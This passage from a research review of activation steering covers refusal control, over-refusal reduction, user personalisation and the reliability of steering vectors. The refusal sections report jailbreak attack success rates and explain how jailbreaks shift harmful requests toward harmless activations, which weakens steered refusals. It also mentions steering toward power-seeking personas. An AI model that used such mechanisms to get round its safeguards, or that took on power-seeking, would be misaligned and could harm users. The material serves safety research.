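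The edits also changed refusal outside their target categories. After the edit for crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 90% of the health prompts in another benchmark, up from 50%, and 100% of the legal ones, up from 65%. The parts of the network selected for different categories overlapped heavily, with any two sharing an average of 57% of their combined components, compared with about 11% for random selections of the same size. This is further evidence that refusals in different categories share a common core, which makes a rule such as "refuse crime but not health questions" harder to apply.

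Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they tuned their own method while limiting how often it refused harmless prompts. CAST's large failures are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences between the methods may be.

### Strengthening refusal with quadratic probes

CAST either adds the full vector or does nothing, whereas a quadratic probe changes the steering gradually with the activation. Zhu and Khalili used a quadratic probe to strengthen refusal in Llama-2-7B and tested the model with three automated methods for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the accuracy on school-level maths problems.

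| Steering method | GCG | TAP | GPTFuzz | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| Linear probe | 10 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 21.8% |
| Mean difference | 10 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 22.6% |
| Angular steering | 9 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 22.5% |
| Spherical steering | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 19.5% |

Angular and spherical steering rotate an activation instead of adding a vector to it. Zhu and Khalili write that the quadratic probe had the lowest rate on all three attacks, but spherical steering did better on GCG, with some loss in maths performance. The quadratic probe beat the mean difference by 1 point on GCG and 3.8 on TAP, and tied with it on GPTFuzz. The comparison has no unsteered model, so we can rank the methods but can't tell how much any of them helped.

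The quadratic probes classified requests about as accurately as the linear one (88.9–94.7% compared with 92.9%). As with truthfulness, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it steered the model. Zhu and Khalili measured side effects with general knowledge, maths and science questions. Such questions rarely sound dangerous, so these tests can't measure whether the steered model refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

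### Reducing over-refusal

Making a model refuse less is riskier than making it refuse more, because a mistake can produce a harmful answer. Goyal and Daumé examined this risk in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), using five steering methods and four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary harmless requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful requests. They fitted the steering vectors on 256 training examples and chose the settings on another 100.

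Each method was tested with and without a constraint meant to protect warranted refusals. For four methods, including the mean difference and the linear probe, the constraint was applied by adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples of desired behaviour. The vector then had to represent both answering the dangerous-sounding requests and refusing the harmful ones.

The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, builds in the constraint. It computes a mean difference t between harmful and ordinary harmless requests, and another, u, between dangerous-sounding and ordinary harmless requests. It then removes u's component along t, just as directional ablation removes a component from an activation.

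For example, if t is (4, 0) and u is (2, 1), the result is (0, 1). Ablating this vector changes only the second number in an activation and leaves unchanged the first, which separates harmful from harmless requests. This should reduce mistaken refusals without affecting warranted ones.

The table shows the results of this method. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content, and a score of 100 would mean that it found no harmful answers. For the last column, Goyal and Daumé placed known jailbreak prompts in front of the harmful requests.

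| Model | Dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The method reduced over-refusal in all four models, but it also made jailbreaks more effective in all of them. Over-refusal also fell on a harder benchmark of dangerous-sounding requests, where the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 43% to 100%. Safety on plain harmful requests hardly changed, and neither did general knowledge and maths scores. A developer who didn't test jailbreaks would therefore conclude that the method was precise.

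The other methods had the same weakness, lowering safety under jailbreaks by 19 to 30 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The constraint seems to have made little difference, because the results without it were similar.

Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. A vector that increases compliance for activations near the harmless ones therefore also affects harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Partial orthogonalisation protects the direction that separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but this helps little if a jailbreak has already removed most of that separation.

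The same problem would probably affect a conditional method. A developer could use a condition vector to reduce refusals only for requests that the model represents as harmless. But a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless to the model could also meet that condition.

So far, steering can reduce over-refusal without weakening refusals of openly harmful requests, but it makes models more likely to comply with disguised ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, partial orthogonalisation raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered by 28 points and lowered safety under jailbreaks by 9. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share answered rose by only 9 points, while safety under jailbreaks fell by 25. Before steering, the smaller model refused far more harmless requests and was much harder to jailbreak, so it had more room to improve and a larger margin of safety.

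Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose users send Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous for every jailbreak attempt. If we read the safety score as the share of safe answers, steering would produce 9 more useful answers and 0.25 more harmful ones, or 36 extra useful answers for each extra harmful one. That might be acceptable if the worst harmful answer is an insult, but not if it could help someone build a weapon.

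Training may reduce mistaken refusals with less loss of safety than steering. According to Joad and colleagues, Kim and Kim (2026) reduced mistaken refusals and preserved safety by training models on reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases. Goyal and Daumé did not compare steering with training, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to steering. They chose steering strengths by comparing answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous with answers to harmful requests that don't use jailbreaks. Including jailbreaks in that step might reduce the loss, although they note that the protection might not extend to new kinds of attack.

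## Can steering fit a model to an individual user?

A refusal vector changes a model in the same way for every user, but personalisation needs settings that differ from person to person. Developers have tried two ways of finding these settings. One uses probes to read and change what the model has already inferred about the user from the conversation, such as their age or education. The other computes steering vectors for a person's preferences from their choices, writing or feedback.

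### The model's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard beside it. The dashboard shows how the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change each representation.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat wrote 13,900 labelled conversations, each with an imaginary user of a specified kind. GPT-4 then inferred the users' attributes from the text. Its answers matched the intended label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't determine education unless the user mentioned it.

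Chen and colleagues trained two sets of logistic regression probes on these conversations, taking the activations from different places:

- **Reading probes** use an extra chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and take the activation at its last token.
- **Control probes** take the activation at the last token of the user's own message, just before the model answers.

They tested both sets as steering vectors on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward opposite values such as "adolescent" and "older adult", and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its value. Random guessing would be right half the time.

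| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probes | Accuracy, control probes | Steering success, reading probes | Steering success, control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but steered better, succeeding on 117 of the 120 questions compared with 105. Both pushes were the same size, so steering strength can't explain the gap. The result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the most useful activations come from just before the behaviour.

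Steering a model's assumptions about the user can change the facts it states as well as its tone. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

### What people found with the dashboard

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Some of this gap could be due to chance, since there were only 8 men and 11 women. Several women noticed the errors and found them frustrating.

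An incorrect dashboard entry could still explain the model's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model represented him as a woman. The probe had read the model's representation accurately, and he could correct the entry.

Even when the entries were correct, the model gave some groups worse answers. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers this way, and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them "didn't actually match my profile". When another participant set socioeconomic status to low, the model cut a planned ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. But removing every stereotype wouldn't suit everyone either, since the man who was offered dresses would have welcomed conventional advice for men.

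On a seven-point scale, participants rated their desire to see the model's inferences about them at 6.1 on average, and their desire to control those inferences at 6.0. They were mostly students and researchers, so other users might care less. Five described the inferences as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. A company could use the same probes without a dashboard and steer its model according to a profile the user has never seen. Such a profile can affect safety as well as style, since *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's refusals depend on what it infers about the user.

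### Training a vector on preferred answers

Demographic attributes are a crude guide to what someone wants. A developer can instead use examples of preferred and rejected answers, and the simplest method is to steer with the mean difference between the model's activations on the two sets. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this method often fails when the examples differ only in an answer letter, as in contrastive activation addition.

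One of their examples is a question about whether to keep buried gold without telling the authorities, where "A" means keeping it. They added the mean-difference vector for wealth-seeking to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and put "A" after the question. The model still advised against keeping the gold. The activation at "A" therefore may not represent an intention to give the answer "A" stands for.

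Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on complete answers. Each example has a question, an answer T that shows the target behaviour and an answer O that shows the opposite. At each training step, the method picks d = 1 or d = −1 at random and adds d·v to the activations at one layer. For each answer, let

G = log(probability with steering / probability without steering)

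Training then adjusts v, and nothing else in the model, to reduce

loss = −log σ(dβ(G for T − G for O))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Suppose β is 1 and adding v doubles the probability of T and halves that of O. The two values of G are then 0.69 and −0.69, so their difference is 1.39, σ of that difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. A vector with no effect would have a loss of 0.69. When d is −1, the loss falls only if subtracting v makes O more likely relative to T. A vector that works in only one direction therefore still has a high loss on about half of the steps.

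GPT-4 rated the model's open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. For power-seeking, the average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the BiPO vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO produced a wider range than mean differences for this and the other three personas tested. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed within half a percentage point of the original 45.9%. The vectors also worked in two other models fine-tuned from Llama 2, one of them for Chinese.

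Despite the paper's title, these vectors represent traits of an assistant, such as power-seeking, rather than the preferences of real users. The steering is personal only in that each user could choose how strongly to apply a vector. Training a vector on one person's choices is a natural next step, but the experiments don't test whether the result would satisfy that person.

### Vectors from a person's own writing

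Many people have already supplied examples of their taste in the form of old emails, posts and reviews. To compute a style vector from them, a developer has the model write its own version of each text from the same starting point, such as the product and the star rating, and takes

v = average of (activation for the user's text − activation for the model's version)

Both versions are about the same subject, so much of the subject matter cancels out. Some of what remains is impersonal, because a review also contains stock phrases that anyone might use.

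Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to separate the personal parts. They measure how much the user's other texts help a language model to predict each token:

Δ = log p(token, given the user's other texts) − log p(token, without them)

Δ is log 4 = 1.39 if the other reviews raise the probability of "gem" from 0.5% to 2%, but only 0.10 if they raise the probability of "movie" from 40% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues used a cutoff of 1 for reviews, so SteerX would keep "gem" and drop "movie". A language model then turns the kept words into a short description of the user's style, and the description's activation partly replaces the original text's activation in the formula for v.

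This last step may introduce a new error. A description of someone's reviews is not a review, so subtracting the model's version leaves both the user's style and the difference between describing and reviewing. That difference occurs in every pair, so averaging over more texts would not remove it.

Zhao and colleagues tested SteerX with two Qwen3 models on Amazon reviews and Reddit posts by 100 very active users. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of a generated text matches what the user wrote. All the personalised methods also had the user's two most relevant past texts in the prompt.

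| Method | Reviews, 8B | Reviews, 14B | Posts, 8B | Posts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Two past texts in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
| Style vector | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| Style vector with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| Context steering | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.224 |
| Context steering with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.233 |

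Most of the improvement came from putting two past texts in the prompt. Also adding a style vector left the scores for reviews almost unchanged and slightly lowered those for posts. SteerX improved the style vector's scores by at most 0.004.

Context steering did better, but it changes the model's next-token scores rather than its activations. It computes the scores with and without the user's texts and adds a multiple of the difference to the final scores. These results are therefore weak evidence for style vectors, although they suggest that filtering out impersonal words is useful.

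Zhao and colleagues report larger gains, such as 29% for the best method on reviews with the smaller model. That figure is the average of the relative gains on four measures. About three-quarters of it comes from BLEU, another measure of matching words, which rose from 1.9 to 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Imitating a translator from 20 examples

Style is easier to isolate in translation, where the content is fixed. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used novels in seven languages that two professionals had each translated into English. Classifiers told the two translators and a machine translation apart with 86% accuracy on average. Two human judges, who only had to tell human from machine translations of *Pinocchio*, were right about 60% of the time.

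The models also represent style internally. Scalena and colleagues put 20 example translations in the prompt and trained a probe on the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any of its own translation. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the probe predicted with about 95% accuracy which style the classifier would assign to that translation.

The steering method starts from 20 examples of the target translator's work and 20 contrasting ones, either machine translations or the other translator's work. It then selects the 40 sparse autoencoder features that best identify each style. During translation, it raises features typical of the target whenever they are below their usual level for that style, and lowers features typical of the contrasting style whenever they are above theirs.

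The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the target translator. The steering results in the last row use the other translator's work as the contrast.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o's description of the style in the prompt | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 24% | 31% | 32% |
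| Mean difference | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 27% | 35% | 33% |

With twenty examples, the models moved noticeably toward a translator's style but did not imitate it reliably. Steering with features did only slightly better than putting the examples in the prompt, and it requires a sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train if nobody has published one for the model.

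Prompting and steering also seem to affect the model in similar ways. A probe trained only on prompted activations recognised 93–94% of the cases where steering had changed the style. This would explain why the two methods performed similarly.

An automatic measure of translation quality hardly changed at moderate steering strengths. At very high strengths, the classifier rated translations in some languages as almost 100% human, but these translations were often nonsensical, so a high style score means little unless someone also checks the quality of the text.

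### Learning from feedback

People's preferences change, and a vector computed once from old texts can't follow them. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, designed an assistant that updates its vectors as it is used. It makes suggestions without being asked, so it has to learn when interruptions are welcome and how much it may do on its own. For each user, it keeps a separate vector and strength for five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and context. It updates them as follows:

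1. The user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives it less than 3 out of 5 for one of the five kinds. The user can also explain what was wrong.
2. The explanation becomes a positive example and the unwanted suggestion a negative one. The vector is the difference between the running averages of their activations.
3. The strength for that kind of preference rises, up to a fixed limit.
4. If no recent feedback supports the preference, a decay factor gradually reduces the strength.
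5. The assistant adds all five vectors, each multiplied by its strength, whenever it generates a response.

Suppose each complaint adds 0.5 to the steering strength and the decay factor is 0.9. Three complaints about interruptions raise the strength to 1.5, and ten interactions without further feedback reduce it to 0.52. Decay gradually removes the effect of outdated preferences. But users also stop complaining when their problem is solved, so the assistant could start interrupting again unless good ratings count as support. One of the examples is a user's comment and the other is an assistant's suggestion, so the vector may partly encode that difference in form.

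Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant mainly on 1,000 users simulated by GPT-4.1. They first fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 100,000 simulated interactions, without adapting it to individual users. This raised the share of correct decisions about whether to interrupt from 15% to 74%. For activities left out of the fine-tuning, steering the model for individual users added 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 20.4) and didn't improve the users' ratings of the interaction. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what users have in common.

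The results also depended heavily on which model played the users. The assistant's timing was right 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant had learned from users played by GPT-4.1, so some of its apparent skill probably came from fitting the way GPT-4.1 plays users.

In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalised assistant's reply to an untailored one in 62% of comparisons. But the personalised replies were fitted to simulated users rather than to the participants, so this result is better evidence of the replies' general quality than of personalisation. In a second part, participants gave feedback over ten interactions, and those whose assistant adapted reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction on average than those whose assistant stayed the same. Each group had only about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues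 treat this difference as descriptive.

### Sliders, calibration and learning in the background

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let people steer a model themselves and asked what they thought of it. They trained logistic regression probes on pairs of opposite preferences, such as budget and luxury, and used the probe weights as steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B. Fourteen people tried a plain chatbot and three steerable ones:

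- **Select** has a slider from −100 to 100 that users can move at any time.
- **Calibrate** shows two answers with different strengths before the conversation and moves the strengths toward the preferred answer. If the strengths are −60 and 60 and the user slightly prefers the second answer, the first strength moves to the midpoint, 0. After two or three rounds, the chatbot uses the average of the two.
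- **Learn** has no control. It adjusts the strength from the user's messages, so a complaint that gifts are too expensive moves it toward "budget".

Before the test, participants rated their preferences on a scale of 1 to 10. Bo and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with Yelp reviews, for example of cheap and expensive restaurants, to measure how strongly the answers expressed each preference. A participant's favourite is the chatbot they were most likely to use again.

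| Chatbot | Correlation of answers with steering strength | Correlation of answers with the user's preference | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 | 6 people |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 | 3 people |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 | 5 people |
| Plain chatbot | – | 0.11 | nobody |

Calibrate's answers matched people's preferences best but had almost no relation to the steering strength, so steering can't be the main reason for the match. Users seem to have made up for poor calibration by typing what they wanted. For example, one participant ended up at −75, far toward "budget", and then repeatedly asked for designer gifts. Select gives better evidence for steering because its answers followed both the slider and the user's preference.

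Even this evidence is tentative. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people could easily be chance, so Bo and colleagues seem to have counted every reply as a separate observation when they calculated significance. They acknowledge that their plain chatbot was a weak comparison, because it didn't help users describe their preferences.

Every participant's favourite was one of the steerable chatbots, but no steerable design scored significantly higher than the plain one on satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of use. Participants disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Some wanted the slider because it kept them in control, while others preferred to talk and let the system adjust itself. One compared Calibrate to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking which of two lenses is better. Learn displayed the preference it had inferred as a percentage, which some found helpful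 and one called "judgy". As with TalkTuner, several people wanted to be able to correct the system's inferences about them.

### Thirty-six writing preferences

Bo and colleagues steered one preference at a time, and each was a simple scale between two opposites. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested a much wider range of preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 36 writing preferences included bullet points, sarcasm and the style of an old radio broadcast.

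For each preference, the model answered general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions to show the style or to avoid it. The steering vector was the mean difference between the two sets of answers. Subbiah and colleagues then tried two layers and a range of strengths, and chose the setting that expressed the preference most while keeping the text coherent. They scored the vectors with the same kind of questions and the same AI judge they had used to choose the setting, so the first results are a best case for steering.

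Even so, some vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent. In both models, the ten most effective vectors included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included rhyme, screenplay style, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, conditional expressions and third-person narration. A few vectors worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and words that imitate sounds in Llama.

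Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for features that affect a whole text and that models already use often. This is plausible because a fixed vector pushes every token in the same way. A constant push suits a formal tone but is poorly suited to rhyme, which requires a particular sound only at the end of each line.

When the same vectors were applied to 125 summaries and 100 emails, many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became stronger, perhaps because summaries are short anyway. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since a different AI judge rated the summaries and emails on a different scale. Even so, a vector tuned on questions about coffee may not work when a user asks for a summary.

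Subbiah and colleagues averaged activations over whole answers. Taking them from just before the answer might improve these results, so the study is better evidence of the limits of this common method than of the limits of steering in general.

### Why preferences interfere

A real user has several preferences at once, and the steering vectors for them may overlap. Suppose the vector for informal tone is u = (5, 0) and the vector for emojis is w = (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, which is plausible because informal texts contain more emojis. Suppose also that the strength of each effect depends on how far the activation moves along its vector.

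| Added to the activation | Movement along "informal" | Movement along "emojis" |
|---|---|---|
| u = (5, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| u + w = (9, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| u − w = (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |

When the steering vectors for informality and emojis point in nearly the same direction, adding both for a user who wants informal emails with emojis steers the model almost twice as strongly as intended toward each, which may damage the text. If the user wants informal emails without emojis, subtracting the emoji vector nearly cancels the informality vector, so steering has almost no effect.

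One remedy is to orthogonalise the vectors by removing w's component along u, which leaves (0, 3). Adding this to u gives (5, 3), which moves the activation by 5 along "informal" and 5.8 along "emojis", close to what the first user wanted. Subtracting it from u gives (5, −3), which still moves the activation by 2.2 toward "emojis". To get 5 along "informal" and −5 along "emojis", the developer would have to add (5, −15). This vector is more than three times as long as u or w, so it is more likely to make the text incoherent.

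Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to apply two vectors at once:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the overlap from the second vector, then add both at their individual strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply the vectors by their individual strengths and average them.
- **Unit norm:** scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply the result by one shared strength.

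The first and third differ from using different layers only for pairs that work best at the same layer. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and Subbiah and colleagues treat coherence below 75 as too low. Used alone, the vectors averaged an expression score of about 75 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method | Expression, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Expression, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
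| Orthogonalised | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
| Different layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Tuned mean | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Every method weakened the preferences considerably, and only unit norm kept the text coherent. Removing the overlap between the vectors didn't solve the problem, so overlap can't be the only cause. Even at right angles, two vectors of length 5 add up to one of length 7.1. The search had already chosen the strengths with the greatest effect that kept the text coherent, so there may have been little room to steer harder without losing coherence.

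With most methods, summaries and emails steered toward four preferences at once expressed them weakly or not at all. For unit norm, this is partly a result of the settings. The shared strength was twice the average length of a steering vector, and averaging divides it among the preferences, so each vector has about its normal length with two preferences but only half with four. The strengths tried for single vectors ranged from their full length to about five times that. The weaker vectors explain why the text became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues added preferences. They suggest raising the strength with the number of preferences, which would lose some of that coherence.

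Cao and colleagues had reported much better results with two BiPO vectors. Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together raised the power-seeking score to 2.67, compared with 2.38 for the power-seeking vector alone, and the wealth-seeking score to 2.30, compared with 1.89 for the wealth-seeking vector alone. They present this as the vectors working together, but overlapping vectors would produce the same pattern, like u + w in the example. A user who had set the two strengths separately would not want these increases. Cao and colleagues tested only two pairs and did not report coherence for the combinations, so their results don't conflict with the later study.

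Retuning the strengths for each combination might help, but there are 58,905 ways to choose four preferences out of 36. A developer couldn't test them all in advance and would need a way to predict good strengths from the vectors.

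## Why does steering work on some models, tasks and inputs and not on others?

Being able to predict the effect of steering would be useful even for a single vector, because a vector that improves results on average can still do nothing or have the opposite effect on many inputs.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on every input separately. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality, opinions or goals, and computed a mean difference for each dataset in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they calculated

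m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

using the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the question's steerability.

Suppose that on one question m is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 1.5, and steering works as intended. On another question m is 2, 1.5 and 1 at the same strengths, which gives a slope of −0.5. This question is an anti-steerable input, because adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. The two slopes average 0.5, which looks like a modest success.

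Every dataset contained anti-steerable inputs, and in several they made up almost half. A useless vector would also produce about that proportion if its effects scattered randomly around zero. But in some of the hardest datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them sometimes negative. Where one was negative, the vector consistently pushed a whole group of questions in the wrong direction.

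The answer format explains part of this. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour, and also raises the score of "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". The slope is 3 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 where "No" does, so half the questions are anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues found such biases toward "Yes" or "No" and toward "A" or "B". For example, steering worked better on a corrigibility dataset when the desired answer was "B", and on a self-awareness dataset when it was "A".

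They found these biases even though they had balanced the answers in the training examples, which should remove the effect of the answer letter from the mean difference. Perhaps some behaviours naturally favour a particular word. For example, a vector for agreeableness might favour "Yes" whatever the question. The format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

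If steering lowers m from 5 to 4 on an anti-steerable input, the model still picks the desired answer. The share of anti-steerable inputs is therefore different from the share of inputs on which steering makes the model stop picking the desired answer.

Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat, using different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and a prefilled answer letter. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering pushed the model the wrong way on 29–43% of test questions. This share varied much more across the 36 datasets, from 3% to 50%.

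Vectors from different kinds of prompt could be almost at right angles for the same dataset, with cosines as low as 0.07, but a dataset that was hard to steer with one kind was usually hard to steer with the others. In a longer account of these experiments, Braun found that individual questions were less consistent. The questions that responded most to vectors from one kind of prompt were often not the ones that responded most to vectors from another. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on both the input and the vector.

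### Other prompts and other models

A developer usually computes a steering vector with one prompt and uses it with many others. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Steering was weaker on average with the changed prompts, but the datasets that steered well with the original prompt mostly still steered well (rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen).

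Vectors also transferred somewhat less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently on them (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This is a problem because developers mainly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

Largely the same datasets were hard to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77 under the original prompt and 0.59 under the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Since they had only one dataset for each behaviour, they could not tell whether the behaviour itself was hard to steer or the questions represented it badly.

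Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much larger differences between models. They tested three methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the original studies had used only a handful:

- **DoLa** compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those calculated from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown.
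- **Function vectors** start from the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding their sum to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.
- **Task vectors** serve the same purpose, but replace an activation in the new prompt with one from a prompt that contains examples.

On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of probability on true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama 7B. Of the ten models tested, only this one comes from the model family used in the original DoLa study. DoLa also raised the share in Pythia 6.9B, changed it by at most 0.01 in six other models, and lowered it in two Qwen models, from 0.63 to 0.46 in the larger one.

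The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, counted as successful when the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors met this threshold in 20% of the combinations of model and task at the original settings, and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings. Task vectors met it in 35%.

None of these methods adds a mean difference, so the results are only indirect evidence about the vectors in earlier sections. They don't contradict the correlation of 0.77, because a high rank correlation means only that the datasets have a similar order in both models. Steering could still be far stronger in one of them.

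### Training pairs that point in different directions

Steering may fail because the differences between contrastive pairs are averaged. Suppose one pair gives the difference (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their average is (3, 0) because the second numbers cancel. Both differences have a cosine of 0.6 with this average. If the differences were (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9), the average would be (1, 0) and the cosines only 0.2, so the average would represent neither pair well.

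When all the differences have the same length L and their average is the steering vector v,

average cosine with v = ‖v‖ / L

The length of the steering vector therefore measures how closely the pairs agree. In the most steerable datasets, Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, so the average cosine between them was roughly 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, it was more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below about 0.25. Across the 36 datasets, those whose pairs agreed more closely tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

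The relation between pair agreement and effect size may come partly from steering strength. Most of the experiments used a multiplier of 1, so datasets whose pairs disagreed generally got a shorter vector and a weaker push. A weaker push can't explain the anti-steerable inputs, because halving a small push halves its effect without reversing it.

Braun also tested how well the two classes separate along the mean difference, using the discriminability index

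d′ = gap between the class averages / √(average of the two variances)

The classes did not overlap along this direction in the most steerable datasets, but overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant could separate the classes completely even in datasets that were hard to steer. With only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, such separation is almost always possible, so it does not predict whether steering will work.

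Agreement and separation help predict whether steering will succeed, but nobody has shown that they cause it to succeed. Braun suggests that agreement, separation and steering success may all depend on whether the model represents the behaviour along a single direction.

The same experiments give another reason to doubt that agreement between pairs is what makes steering reliable. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the pairs agree so closely that ten were usually enough for a stable vector, but steering was no more reliable. This is probably because every pair then contained the same two opposing instructions, whose contribution was nearly identical each time. Agreement is therefore informative only when the datasets share a prompt format.

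Bas and Novak found no such predictor among their 50 behaviours. The gap between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.05 with steering success. But they used the raw size of the gap, without dividing by the spread or checking whether the pairs agreed in direction. They also describe the gap as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

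### Concepts that don't reach the output

Even when the pairs agree, the later layers may not turn the vector into the intended words. The model's last step shows how a vector affects the output. If W is the final matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the scores after steering are

W(h + a·v) = Wh + a·Wv

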